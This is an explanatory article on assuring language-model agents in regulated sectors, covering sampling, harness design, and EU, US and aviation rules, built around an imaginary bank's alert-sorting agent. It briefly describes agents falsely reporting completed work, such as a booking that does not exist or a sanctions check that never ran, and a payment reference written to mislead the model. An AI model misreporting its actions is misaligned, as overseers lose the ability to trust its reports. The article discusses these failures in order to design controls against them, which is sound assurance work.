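# Assuring AI systems in regulated sectors: how to measure, limit, review and replay what they do

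## What assurance is and how a language-model agent works

A regulated sector is an industry in which a firm needs a public authority's permission to operate or to sell its product, and the authority can inspect the firm and withdraw that permission. Examples include banking, pharmaceuticals, hospital care and civil aviation. Firms in these sectors have long had to show that their equipment and software behave acceptably. They aim to provide assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

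Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It approves software only for its role in a particular function of a particular aeroplane, because the hazards lie in the surroundings in which the software runs. By the same reasoning, nobody can assure a language model in general, though a bank can hope to assure one stated use of it, with known data, staff and limits.

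Traditional assurance also depends on knowing how the mechanism works. Engineers specify the system, verify that it meets the specification, and set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use. Bloomfield and Rushby consider specification and verification difficult for systems that rely on machine learning, because nobody has strong knowledge of how a learned model operates in a particular instance. A regulator therefore wants other kinds of evidence. Measurement shows how often the system is wrong, which no one can work out by reading a learned model's code. Limits on what the system can do cap the damage from errors that testing missed. Human review puts an accountable person in charge of decisions that could seriously hurt a customer or a patient. If a run can be replayed, the firm can establish after a complaint or a loss what the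 system received, what it did, and where it went wrong.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are mostly words or parts of words, and Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* estimates that 100 tokens come to roughly 60 to 80 words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, describes how a model processes text. Software first turns the prompt, the text that goes into the model, into a list of integers, each of which points to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces output tokens one after another, and software turns them back into text.

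A language model generates each output token in two steps. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and then a separate, much simpler procedure picks one. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to these probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. A 300-word answer therefore takes about 400 or 500 picks, and one unusual pick near the start changes the input to every later one.

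Temperature is a setting that controls how random the picks are. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the next token has to be one of three words, with "escalate" at 60%, "investigate" at 30% and "dismiss" at 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, so "escalate" is chosen more often. At a temperature of 2 they are closer together, at 47%, 33% and 19%. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so by convention the software takes the most probable token every time.

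Setting the temperature to zero, as a bank might first want to do, is not always wise or possible. Google Cloud recommends starting at 1.0, and suggests a setting of at least 0.1 when a model's output fails to end. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature and two related sampling settings out of their requests. According to the guide, developers also cannot switch off the reasoning these models generate before an answer, which adds to the number of picks in every run.

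### How a harness turns a model into an agent

A model can only output text, so it cannot look up a customer or check a list on its own. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and stores its records. A tool is any function the harness can run on request, such as a database query or a payment instruction. The model and harness together make an agent.

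The model and the harness work in a loop, which Bolin describes for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task, instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs either a final answer or a request to call a particular tool with particular arguments. When the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. Some agents repeat the loop hundreds of times for one task. When the text grows too long for the model, the Codex harness replaces the history with a shorter version.

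The meaning of "harness" varies slightly. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses it for the loop only and uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, while the broader sense of "harness" covers both.

Because the harness carries out every action, the bank can place a check between the model's request and its execution. The harness also affects the result. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), by IBM researcher Raffi Khatchadourian, reports experiments on an agent that sorted transaction alerts. When the harness could not find a valid decision in the model's output, it filled in "investigate", and the surviving records do not distinguish these defaults from decisions the model produced. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

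A test result therefore applies to a whole configuration, meaning everything fixed for a run: model version, prompt, settings, tools, harness code and data sources. Holding all of that fixed is hard. Bolin recounts that an early version of Codex's support for external tools failed to list them in a consistent order, so prompts could differ even when nobody had changed a tool. This made the system slower and more expensive. For a bank, it would also mean that two supposedly identical runs had different inputs. Khatchadourian found in the same experiments that requests to Anthropic's models had left out the temperature, although the logs recorded it as zero.

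### One alert, from start to finish

An imaginary bank uses monitoring software that compares payments with a set of rules and raises 2,000 alerts a day. One alert in 50, or 40 a day, is truly suspicious, meaning that an experienced investigator with all the facts would report it to the authorities. The other 1,960 are innocent.

The bank wants an agent to do the first sorting. The agent's design follows the alert-sorting task in Khatchadourian's experiments, which used 50 invented alerts. It has three tools: a sanctions check on a named person or company, a customer profile, and a risk score. It must make one of three decisions. "Dismiss" closes the alert, "investigate" sends it to an analyst, and "escalate" sends it straight to a senior compliance officer.

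For example, a small furniture importer that has been a customer for six years pays €48,000 to a supplier it has never paid before. A rule about large first payments then raises an alert.

1. The harness builds a prompt from the bank's standing instructions, the descriptions of the three tools and the details of the payment.
2. The model outputs a request for the sanctions check, with the supplier's name as the argument. The harness runs the check and appends the result, which is "no match".
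3. On the next pass the model outputs a request for the customer profile. It comes back as low risk, with usual payments of €5,000 to €15,000.
4. The model then requests the risk score, and the tool returns 64 out of 100.
5. On the fourth pass the output contains no request. It is a short paragraph about the size of the payment, and it ends in "investigate". The harness extracts that word and puts the alert in an analyst's queue.

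The bank has to confirm that the alert reached the analyst's queue, whatever the agent wrote in its closing paragraph. Anthropic illustrates this difference between the transcript of a run and its outcome with a flight-booking agent, which may report in its last message that it booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

### Three sources of variation

Suppose the bank runs the same alert again the next morning and gets "escalate". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that when results vary like this, testers may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a real defect, chance in sampling, the environment, or a mixture of these. If the configuration was the same on both days, the difference could have come from three places, which call for different remedies, though people often attribute it entirely to the model being random.

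Sampling introduces variation deliberately. On the second run, the random pick may have put the supplier's trading name into the sanctions check instead of its registered name, and the trading name may have produced a partial match. Every step after that would rest on different information. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports a similar case from an experiment on handling errors in financial data. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 worked through one case three times, using the same four tools in the same order and reaching the same decision. But the search term it used to look for earlier fixes differed. The first run's term found nothing, while the term in the other two runs retrieved an entry that summarised 50 earlier cases. An engineer who compared only the returned results might well have concluded, wrongly, that the database had changed.

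Unintended numerical differences in the computation occur even at a temperature of zero. Google Cloud describes responses at that setting as "mostly deterministic", meaning that identical input mostly gives identical output. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, the main cause is that rounding changes with the number of requests a server processes together, which depends on other customers' traffic. The differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally probable. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random picks, does not remove these differences, and Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when a developer sets one.

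The third source lies outside the model. The authorities may have added the supplier to the sanctions list overnight, so the tool now returns a match. "Escalate" is then correct, and an agent that repeated yesterday's "investigate" would be wrong. Khatchadourian distinguishes rerunning an agent on unchanged data, which tests whether its behaviour repeats, from rerunning it on changed data, which tests how it responds to new evidence. Before comparing runs, someone has to write down which decisions should stay the same.

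The bank can find the source by elimination. It freezes the tools' data as they stood on the first day and runs the alert many times. If the decision no longer varies, changed data is the likely explanation. If it still varies, the cause is sampling or computation. The bank can separate these by running another batch at temperature zero, where any remaining variation could not come from sampling. This last test is unavailable on a model such as Claude Fable 5.2, where Anthropic has developers omit the temperature, so the bank could not tell which of the two caused the variation. The bank is responsible for keeping a copy of what the tools returned and for the sampling settings where the vendor offers them, while whoever runs the servers is responsible for numerical differences.

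### Variation is not the same as error

Even if all this work succeeds and the importer's alert gives "investigate" a hundred times out of a hundred, that answer could still be wrong because, as Khatchadourian puts it, "A constant wrong answer has perfect agreement".

In the *DFAH-Bench* experiments, Khatchadourian tested two automated checkers that decide whether to allow a proposed banking action, block it, or hold it for review. He constructed 108 situations in which an explicit rule determined the correct verdict, and ran each checker three times on each situation.

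| | First checker | Second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of repeats giving the most common verdict | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations with a wrong verdict all three times | 9 | 46 |

The more repeatable checker was much less accurate. Some of its mistakes had little practical effect, because "block" and "review" both stop the action. But it also blocked 40 of 107 permitted actions and allowed 36 of 108 for which necessary evidence was missing. The situations were invented, so these error rates do not carry over to a real bank, but one counterexample is enough to show that repeatable answers are not necessarily accurate. In a smaller example from the same work, closer to the alert desk, a model that compared account records returned "investigate" all three times for a discrepancy of 2,000 cents, although the rule required "escalate"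 from 1,000 cents upwards.

The imaginary bank could build a perfectly repeatable agent with a single line of code that dismisses every alert. Each day, the agent would be right about 1,960 of 2,000 alerts, or 98%, but it would miss all 40 suspicious payments.

Runs can also vary without error. One run on the importer's payment might check the sanctions list before the customer profile, while another checks them in the reverse order. The records differ, but both runs retrieve the same facts and send the alert to the same analyst's queue.

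## Finding out what the regulator requires

A bank cannot decide how much variation or error to accept until it knows which rules apply to its agent and what an inspector may want to see. Regulators rarely publish a checklist of evidence. They set general duties, and someone at the firm has to turn each duty into a document, a record or a number. The work goes best in this order:

1. Establish the status of the text. A law binds the firm, guidance usually does not, and a draft may still change.
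2. Read the scope clause, because it may exclude language models altogether.
3. Turn each duty into something the firm could hand to an inspector. Note when it has to exist and who answers for it.
4. Sort these items by purpose: measuring the system, limiting it, reviewing its decisions, or replaying a run. If a group is empty, the firm has to set its own standard there.

### Drug manufacturing: a draft that excludes language models

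Companies that make medicines for the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules for controlling production. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates from many countries, opened a consultation on a new annex about AI. The draft, *Annex 22*, is six pages long and specific enough to turn into a list of requirements almost line by line.

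The draft's scope clause defines critical applications as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these, it allows only models that are fully deterministic and static, meaning they do not keep learning during use. It rules out generative AI and large language models by name. Manufacturers may use them for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

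The draft does not apply to banks, but its duties translate easily to the alert desk.

| Duty in the draft | Evidence for an inspector | Equivalent at the alert desk |
|---|---|---|
| An expert describes the intended use, including common and rare inputs (3.1) | A description with an approval date before testing began | A list of alert types, down to those that turn up once a year |
| An expert sets acceptance criteria, at least as high as the performance of the old process (4.2, 4.3) | Dated thresholds, and a measurement of the old process | The share of the 40 suspicious payments a day that analysts catch now |
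| The firm keeps test data away from development and training (6.1–6.3) | Access logs, and a record of when and how often each set served as a test | Past alerts that the agent's developers have never seen |
| The firm considers an "undecided" result when the model's confidence is very low (9.2) | A threshold and a log of confidence scores | A rule for sending doubtful alerts to an analyst |
| The firm documents every change and decides whether to retest (10.1) | A change log with reasons for each decision not to retest | An entry whenever the bank or its vendor alters the agent |

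The second row may take the most work. Drapeau (2026) observes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. The imaginary bank would have to sample alerts its analysts have already closed and ask experienced investigators to decide them again.

### Is determinism the right dividing line?

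The exclusion may not last. *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency's page on the draft, reports that responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI. The agency therefore held a workshop on possible safeguards. Experts presented evidence in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on 1 July. The agency asked, among other things, how reliably guardrails can prevent or contain fabricated data, what evidence would show that they work, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards. It expects the workshop to produce a report.

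No final text of Annex 22 had appeared by 4 November 2026. The consultant Sachin Bhandari writes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that the draft drew about 1,300 comments and that the agency expected to finish by the end of the year. Until the final text appears, a manufacturer has to plan for both outcomes.

PIC/S gives no reasons for the exclusion in the draft, but the case for it is fairly clear. Validating a system means claiming that test results still apply in production. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a case it passed in testing will pass again in production unless someone changes the configuration. A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so passing a case once shows only that it can get that case right.

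Drapeau adds four difficulties that have little to do with randomness. A manufacturer cannot prove that its test cases were absent from the vendor's training data. A model's explanation of its answer may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The probability a model assigns to its words is not the probability that they are true. And the vendor may change a hosted model without the manufacturer noticing.

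Even so, Drapeau does not think variable output should disqualify a system, because the industry already controls things that vary. A cell-based potency assay, which measures a drug's strength by its effect on living cells, gives a different figure each time. Laboratories handle this with acceptance criteria, suitability checks and monitoring. People vary even more, so manufacturers train them, qualify them for particular tasks and reassess them. Drapeau would likewise qualify a particular person to use a particular version of an AI system for a particular task. If any of these changed, the firm would have to reassess the qualification.

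His model is the aseptic process simulation, which tests sterile production by having operators carry out the whole process with a growth medium in place of the drug. The test gives a single pass or fail result for the room, equipment and staff together.

The comparison with assays answers the point about randomness well, because a firm can repeat a test case many times, measure how much the results vary and set a limit. It answers the problem of hidden changes less well, because a laboratory normally knows when it has switched to a new batch of cells, while the user of a hosted model may not know that the vendor has updated it.

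The comparison with people depends on reviewers noticing errors, and Drapeau concedes that they see a finished output with no reliable trace of how the model arrived at it. Bhandari describes a client that used an AI tool to classify production incidents by risk. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it did not find words such as "sterile" and rated every incident low or medium, including some that should have been high. The quality team approved each classification because it looked plausible, and nobody saw the pattern until someone compared several months of results by site.

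That case is evidence against relying on a reviewer to catch everything, and equally against relying on determinism, because a perfectly repeatable tool would have made the same mistake at the packaging site every time. It would have been more useful to describe the full range of inputs beforehand and monitor whether new inputs still fell within it, which the draft also requires.

The scope clause presents the ban on language models as following from the requirement for deterministic output. But if a manufacturer ran a model on its own servers and got identical output every time, the model would still be banned even though it met that requirement. Control over the version in use is probably a better dividing line than determinism, because it determines whether earlier test results still apply to the current system.

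### US banking: outside the guidance, inside the law

A 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on models in banks until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

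The change matters particularly to an alert desk. The Federal Reserve's accompanying letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, states that the new text also replaces a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law. Regulators have therefore withdrawn the document closest to the imaginary bank's use and put nothing equally specific in its place.

If the bank ran its alert desk in the United States, the guidance would probably cover the risk score, if a statistical model produces it, but not the monitoring software or the agent. The monitoring software applies fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, so it doesn't meet the definition of a model. The footnote excludes the agent. The bank would have guidance on validating the importer's score of 64, but none on validating the agent that decides what to do about it.

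The agent is still subject to supervision even though the guidance does not cover it. In the same footnote, the regulators direct banks to use their existing risk management and governance practices to choose controls for systems outside the guidance. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor management of model risk.

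Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, an article on a compliance blog, lists other rules that may apply to an AI system outside the guidance. Several concern the alert agent:

- **Anti-money-laundering law.** The bank must report suspicious transactions, whether a person or an agent sorts the alerts. It must keep each report and its supporting documents for five years.
- **Data security.** The agent reads customer profiles, so the information security standards under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act apply.
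- **Vendors.** If the bank buys the model or the whole agent, guidance from 2023 on third-party relationships is relevant. Regulators proposed new guidance in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

An agent that influenced credit decisions would also come under Regulation B, which requires lenders to give applicants the specific principal reasons for a refusal, even when the model is complex.

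Regulatory Council warns mainly about systems that a bank labels as outside model-risk guidance and then assigns to nobody. It recommends four records for each use: an entry in the bank's inventory, monitoring results with thresholds, a file on the vendor, and a note of who approved the use and why. These would be a sensible minimum for the alert agent, though they would not show why it dismissed a particular payment. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, confirmed in October 2025 that the reporting rules do not require banks to document a decision not to file a report. The bank should record dismissals anyway, because a wrongly dismissed alert is the case an investigator would later want to reconstruct.

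On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a more specific framework for evaluating how banks use AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

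The framework creates no duties either. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the framework, because its examiner may be using it. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) describes a legal analysis that treats the framework as a way to check existing controls.

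Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, shows what such a check might include. Before deployment, a bank may document what an agent should and should not do, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person should review or suspend it. For the alert agent, that is a page or two about its three tools and three possible decisions. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Average performance alone reveals very little on an alert desk, because an agent that dismissed every alert would still score well.

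State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI.

### The EU AI Act: logging, oversight and accuracy

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its most detailed duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

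The alert agent is probably not high-risk. The list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but it excludes those used to detect financial fraud and does not mention sorting money-laundering alerts. If the bank used the same language model to score loan applicants, that system would be high-risk. The bank therefore has to classify each use separately.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so a lender has to work out whether its logs need the full prompt, every tool result or only the final score. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs they control for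 at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The evidence would therefore include training records, a demonstration that the stop function works, and an organisation chart naming who is responsible for oversight.

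Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum figure and does not require identical output for identical input. Unlike the draft Annex 22, it can therefore accommodate a language model whose answers vary, provided its overall performance stays acceptable.

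A firm could formally meet the logging duty and still be unable to explain an individual decision. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes a test in which a firm picks one real outcome that AI influenced and reconstructs it from records within a short time. For the furniture importer's alert, the bank would have to establish what the agent received, what it produced, who reviewed it, what changed afterwards and which version was in use. The bank could try this next week, even though the Act probably does not require it for the alert desk, and would learn what to add to its logs from any question it could not answer.

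### Aviation: defining the conditions first

The AI Act leaves most aviation safety rules to aviation law, but EU lawmakers must take its high-risk requirements into account when they write those rules. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which is a consultation document and not binding. It covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

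EASA set out the underlying method in a 2024 concept paper. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system has to work. For a camera system that recognises runways, these might include the types of runway, the light and the weather. The developer then shows that the training and test data cover these conditions, verifies the trained model, and verifies it again after converting it into the form that will run on the aircraft's hardware. In service, the system monitors whether its inputs are still within the defined conditions, and it has to record enough data for someone to explain its behaviour afterwards.

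ARP6983/ED-324 is meant to turn this kind of approach into an industry standard. It comes from a joint group from SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies whose standards aviation regulators often accept as a way to comply. The group was still developing it when EASA published the proposal. The standard adds machine-learning steps to the existing processes for developing aircraft systems, software and electronic hardware, and concentrates on models that finish training before they enter service.

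A process standard of this kind sets out the steps a developer should carry out and the evidence each should produce. The acceptable error rate comes from the aircraft's safety assessment, not the standard. Under that assessment, the worst failures have to be extremely improbable, conventionally less than one per billion flight hours. The bank could likewise base its acceptable rate of missed payments on the harm a missed payment does, rather than on the score the agent achieves.

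Defining the operating conditions would be harder for the bank, because nobody can list everything a customer might write in a payment reference the way an engineer can list the types of runway. The alert desk's conditions are still easier to define than a general chatbot's, since every alert comes from a known rule and the agent has only three tools.

### The four regimes side by side

The table sorts these duties by purpose. "Optional" marks points from the OCC's framework for examiners, which banks do not have to follow.

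| | Draft Annex 22 | US banking | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EASA's proposals and ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Draft; no final text by 4 November 2026 | Model guidance excludes agents; other laws still apply | Law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | EASA consultation from November 2025; separate industry standard |
| **Measure** | Criteria set before testing, at least as high as the old process's performance | Monitoring of averages and rare harmful events (optional) | Appropriate accuracy, declared in the instructions | Performance across defined operating conditions |
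| **Limit** | Only static, deterministic models in critical uses | A list of permitted actions, data and systems (optional) | A way to interrupt the system | Monitoring of whether inputs are within those conditions |
| **Review** | Trained operators, with closer monitoring where the firm tests the model less | Approval before action, or supervision with power to intervene (optional) | Competent people who can override the output | Clear roles for the person and the system |
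| **Replay** | Test data, test records and change records | Suspicious-activity reports and supporting documents for five years | Automatic logs, for at least six months in most cases | Data that can explain behaviour afterwards |
| **Silent on** | Agents as such; repeated runs of one case; rebuilding a production run | Required tests, error rates and run records for agents | Minimum accuracy; log contents for most systems; identical output | Specific methods for language-model agents |

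## Stating the task, the hazards and the safety argument

A firm that knows its duties still has to decide exactly what it will show. Aircraft engineers decide this before they test anything, and the accident record suggests they are right to. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the software failures behind modern aircraft accidents came from wrong or missing requirements, and none came from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. In the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, a flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings, and nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

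Bloomfield and Rushby organise the work around four questions. What is the system? How good does it have to be? How should its criticality, meaning the harm a failure could do, affect its development? And how much should anyone trust it? The imaginary bank can answer them in that order.

### What is the system?

A common mistake is to leave people out of the system boundary and draw it around only the equipment or, for AI, the algorithm. At the alert desk, the system includes the model, the harness, the three tools and the analysts who work through the queue. Suppose the agent cautiously sends 300 extra alerts a day to "investigate" and the overloaded analysts begin to skim. If one of them then closes a suspicious alert, the desk has failed, even though the agent passed that alert on correctly.

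The bank writes down the intended use in a paragraph that an inspector could read in a minute:

> The agent makes the first decision on alerts from the bank's payment-monitoring rules. It may consult the sanctions check, the customer profile and the risk score, and it must return "dismiss", "investigate" or "escalate". It cannot move money, contact customers or file reports. If an alert's type is not on the approved list, the alert goes straight to an analyst.

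The exclusions shorten the list of things that can go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that the hazards of a single-purpose system follow from its function and setting, while those of a general chatbot depend on everything people might ask of it. A medical advice tool never needs its language model to explain how to make a chemical weapon, so its developers can rule that out from the start.

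### Listing the hazards

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. In HAZOP, a method that began in the chemical industry, analysts apply guidewords such as "late", "wrong" and "absent" to each output of a system and consider what would happen in each case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need extra guidewords, such as "is a lie" and "is biased". The bank can apply both sets of guidewords to the agent's output.

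| Guideword | What it could mean at the alert desk |
|---|---|
| Wrong | The agent dismisses a suspicious alert, or escalates an innocent one |
| Late | The decision arrives after the payment has left the bank |
| Absent | The harness crashes in the middle of a run and the alert reaches no queue |
| Is biased | On the same facts, the agent escalates customers with foreign names more often |
| Is a lie | The closing paragraph reports a sanctions check that never took place |

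They also suggest imagining an incompetent or malicious person in the same job. A bribed analyst, for example, would close alerts for friends. A customer can't bribe a model, but could try to mislead it with a payment reference such as "payroll, already cleared by compliance".

The bank groups what it finds into three hazards, with the worst at the top:

1. The agent dismisses a suspicious alert. Nobody looks at it again, and the bank fails to report the payment.
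2. The agent escalates innocent customers without good reason, possibly some groups more than others.
3. An alert reaches no queue, or reaches one too late for anyone to act.

Remedies can create new hazards. If engineers add a system to put out fires, they also have to consider what happens when that system fails. The bank might prevent lost alerts by having the harness send every failed run to an analyst, but a server fault could then send the analysts 2,000 alerts in one morning. The team therefore has to review the hazard list whenever the design changes, and stop only when it finds no new hazards.

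Even then the list may have gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby describe hazard analysis as an inexact science that depends on skill and experience, so the bank would benefit from involving a veteran investigator.

### How good does it have to be?

How much risk is tolerable depends on who bears it and who benefits, so it can't be calculated. The bank has to choose a figure and defend it. For the worst hazard, its acceptance criterion is that the agent dismisses at most 1 in 1,000 suspicious alerts. With 40 suspicious alerts a day, that allows one miss about every 25 days, or roughly 15 a year. The executive responsible for financial crime should approve this limit before testing begins, knowing how many misses it allows.

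The criterion needs careful wording because a similar one, "at most 1 wrong decision in 1,000 alerts", would allow two errors a day. If both errors were dismissals of suspicious alerts, the agent would miss 5% of that day's suspicious alerts, fifty times the intended limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a failure rate of one in a billion calls for strong assurance, one in a million for modest assurance and one in a thousand for weak assurance, though they call these allocations speculative. The bank's criterion is at the weak end of this scale, so it could conceivably be tested directly, though that would take thousands of suspicious test cases.

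By the standard of the draft EU rules for medicines, the agent must also do at least as well as the analysts it replaces. The bank has never measured the analysts' performance and can't work it out from its records. These identify only the suspicious payments that analysts reported, so analysts scored on them would always get a perfect result. Any suspicious payments they missed are among the closed alerts. If analysts wrongly dismissed 2% of suspicious alerts, that would be 0.8 a day among some 1,960 correct dismissals, and an investigator would have to re-examine about 2,450 closed alerts to find each one.

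A cheaper way is to slip invented suspicious alerts into the analysts' normal queue and count how many they catch. The bank can later test the agent on the same cases and compare the results directly. But the invented cases will only be as hard to detect as their writers can make them. The bank should probably also re-examine a random sample of closed alerts, to see whether the real cases analysts miss differ from the invented ones.

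Matching the analysts may still be the wrong target. If they miss 1 suspicious alert in 50, an agent that did equally well would miss about 290 a year, and the bank would now know it. If they miss only 1 in 5,000, an agent that just met the bank's own limit would miss more than they do. The bank should therefore apply the stricter of its own limit and the analysts' measured rate.

People may also expect more of a machine than of a person. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that self-driving cars ten times safer than human drivers would be "nowhere near good enough". They think a plausible target could be 100 or even 1,000 times safer. Money laundering does not provoke the same reaction as road deaths, so a bank may not face such a strict target.

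A more practical reason to ask for better than parity is that a single agent may repeat the same mistake on every alert of one type, while twenty analysts tend to miss different things. A launderer who discovers the agent's mistake can exploit it until someone notices. An average miss rate of 1 in 1,000 could hide this problem, so the bank should also check the miss rate for each important type of alert.

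### How criticality changes the work: DO-178C

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers need different methods, not just more effort, to get from everyday reliability to the reliability of a critical system. Testing alone is impractical because engineers would have to run the software for around 115,000 years to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Aviation therefore relies heavily on evidence about how developers designed and built the software.

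DO-178C is the standard that US and European authorities accept for this purpose. A separate safety assessment gives each piece of software a level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

| Level | Worst effect | Requirements that tests must cover | Code that those tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
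| A | Catastrophic | All | Every statement and decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous | All | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | All | Every statement |
| D | Minor | High-level only | No minimum |
| E | None | None | None |

The developer turns the requirements for the whole aircraft system into high-level software requirements, then usually into low-level ones, and then into code. Tracing means recording the links between these in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code and tests, and all code should lead back to a requirement. If the bank required its harness to alert an analyst after two failed tool calls, an inspector could trace that requirement to the code that sends the alert and to a test in which two tool calls fail.

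Tests based on requirements can still miss code that no requirement calls for. Structural coverage addresses this by measuring which parts of the code the tests exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) stresses that engineers must write the tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. Tests written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the code already does. If the tests leave some code unexercised, the team has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

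The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Suppose the harness must block a dismissal if there is a sanctions match *or* the risk score is above 90.

| Test | Sanctions match | Score above 90 | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Block |
| 2 | No | No | Allow |
| 3 | No | Yes | Block |

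Tests 1 and 2 produce both results, which is enough for decision coverage at level B. But they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten the risk score, an omission that test 3 would expose. MC/DC generally needs at least one more test than there are conditions, whereas the number of possible combinations doubles with each added condition. With 36 conditions, 37 tests may be enough for MC/DC, but testing every combination would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second. NASA requires full MC/DC for its safety-critical software.

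DO-178C has limits even for conventional software. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument that the standard leaves implicit. It finds that the standard treats correct software as safe software, which is justified only if the separate safety assessment has supplied the right requirements and the right software level. If the requirements are bad, a developer could follow the standard faithfully and implement them correctly. The paper also finds that neither the standard nor its supporting documents usually explain why a particular set of objectives is enough.

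### Why tracing and coverage say little about a trained network

The bank can apply these methods to its harness because the harness is ordinary code. In Khatchadourian's experiments, for example, tracing would have meant that someone had to justify the default to "investigate" by citing a requirement.

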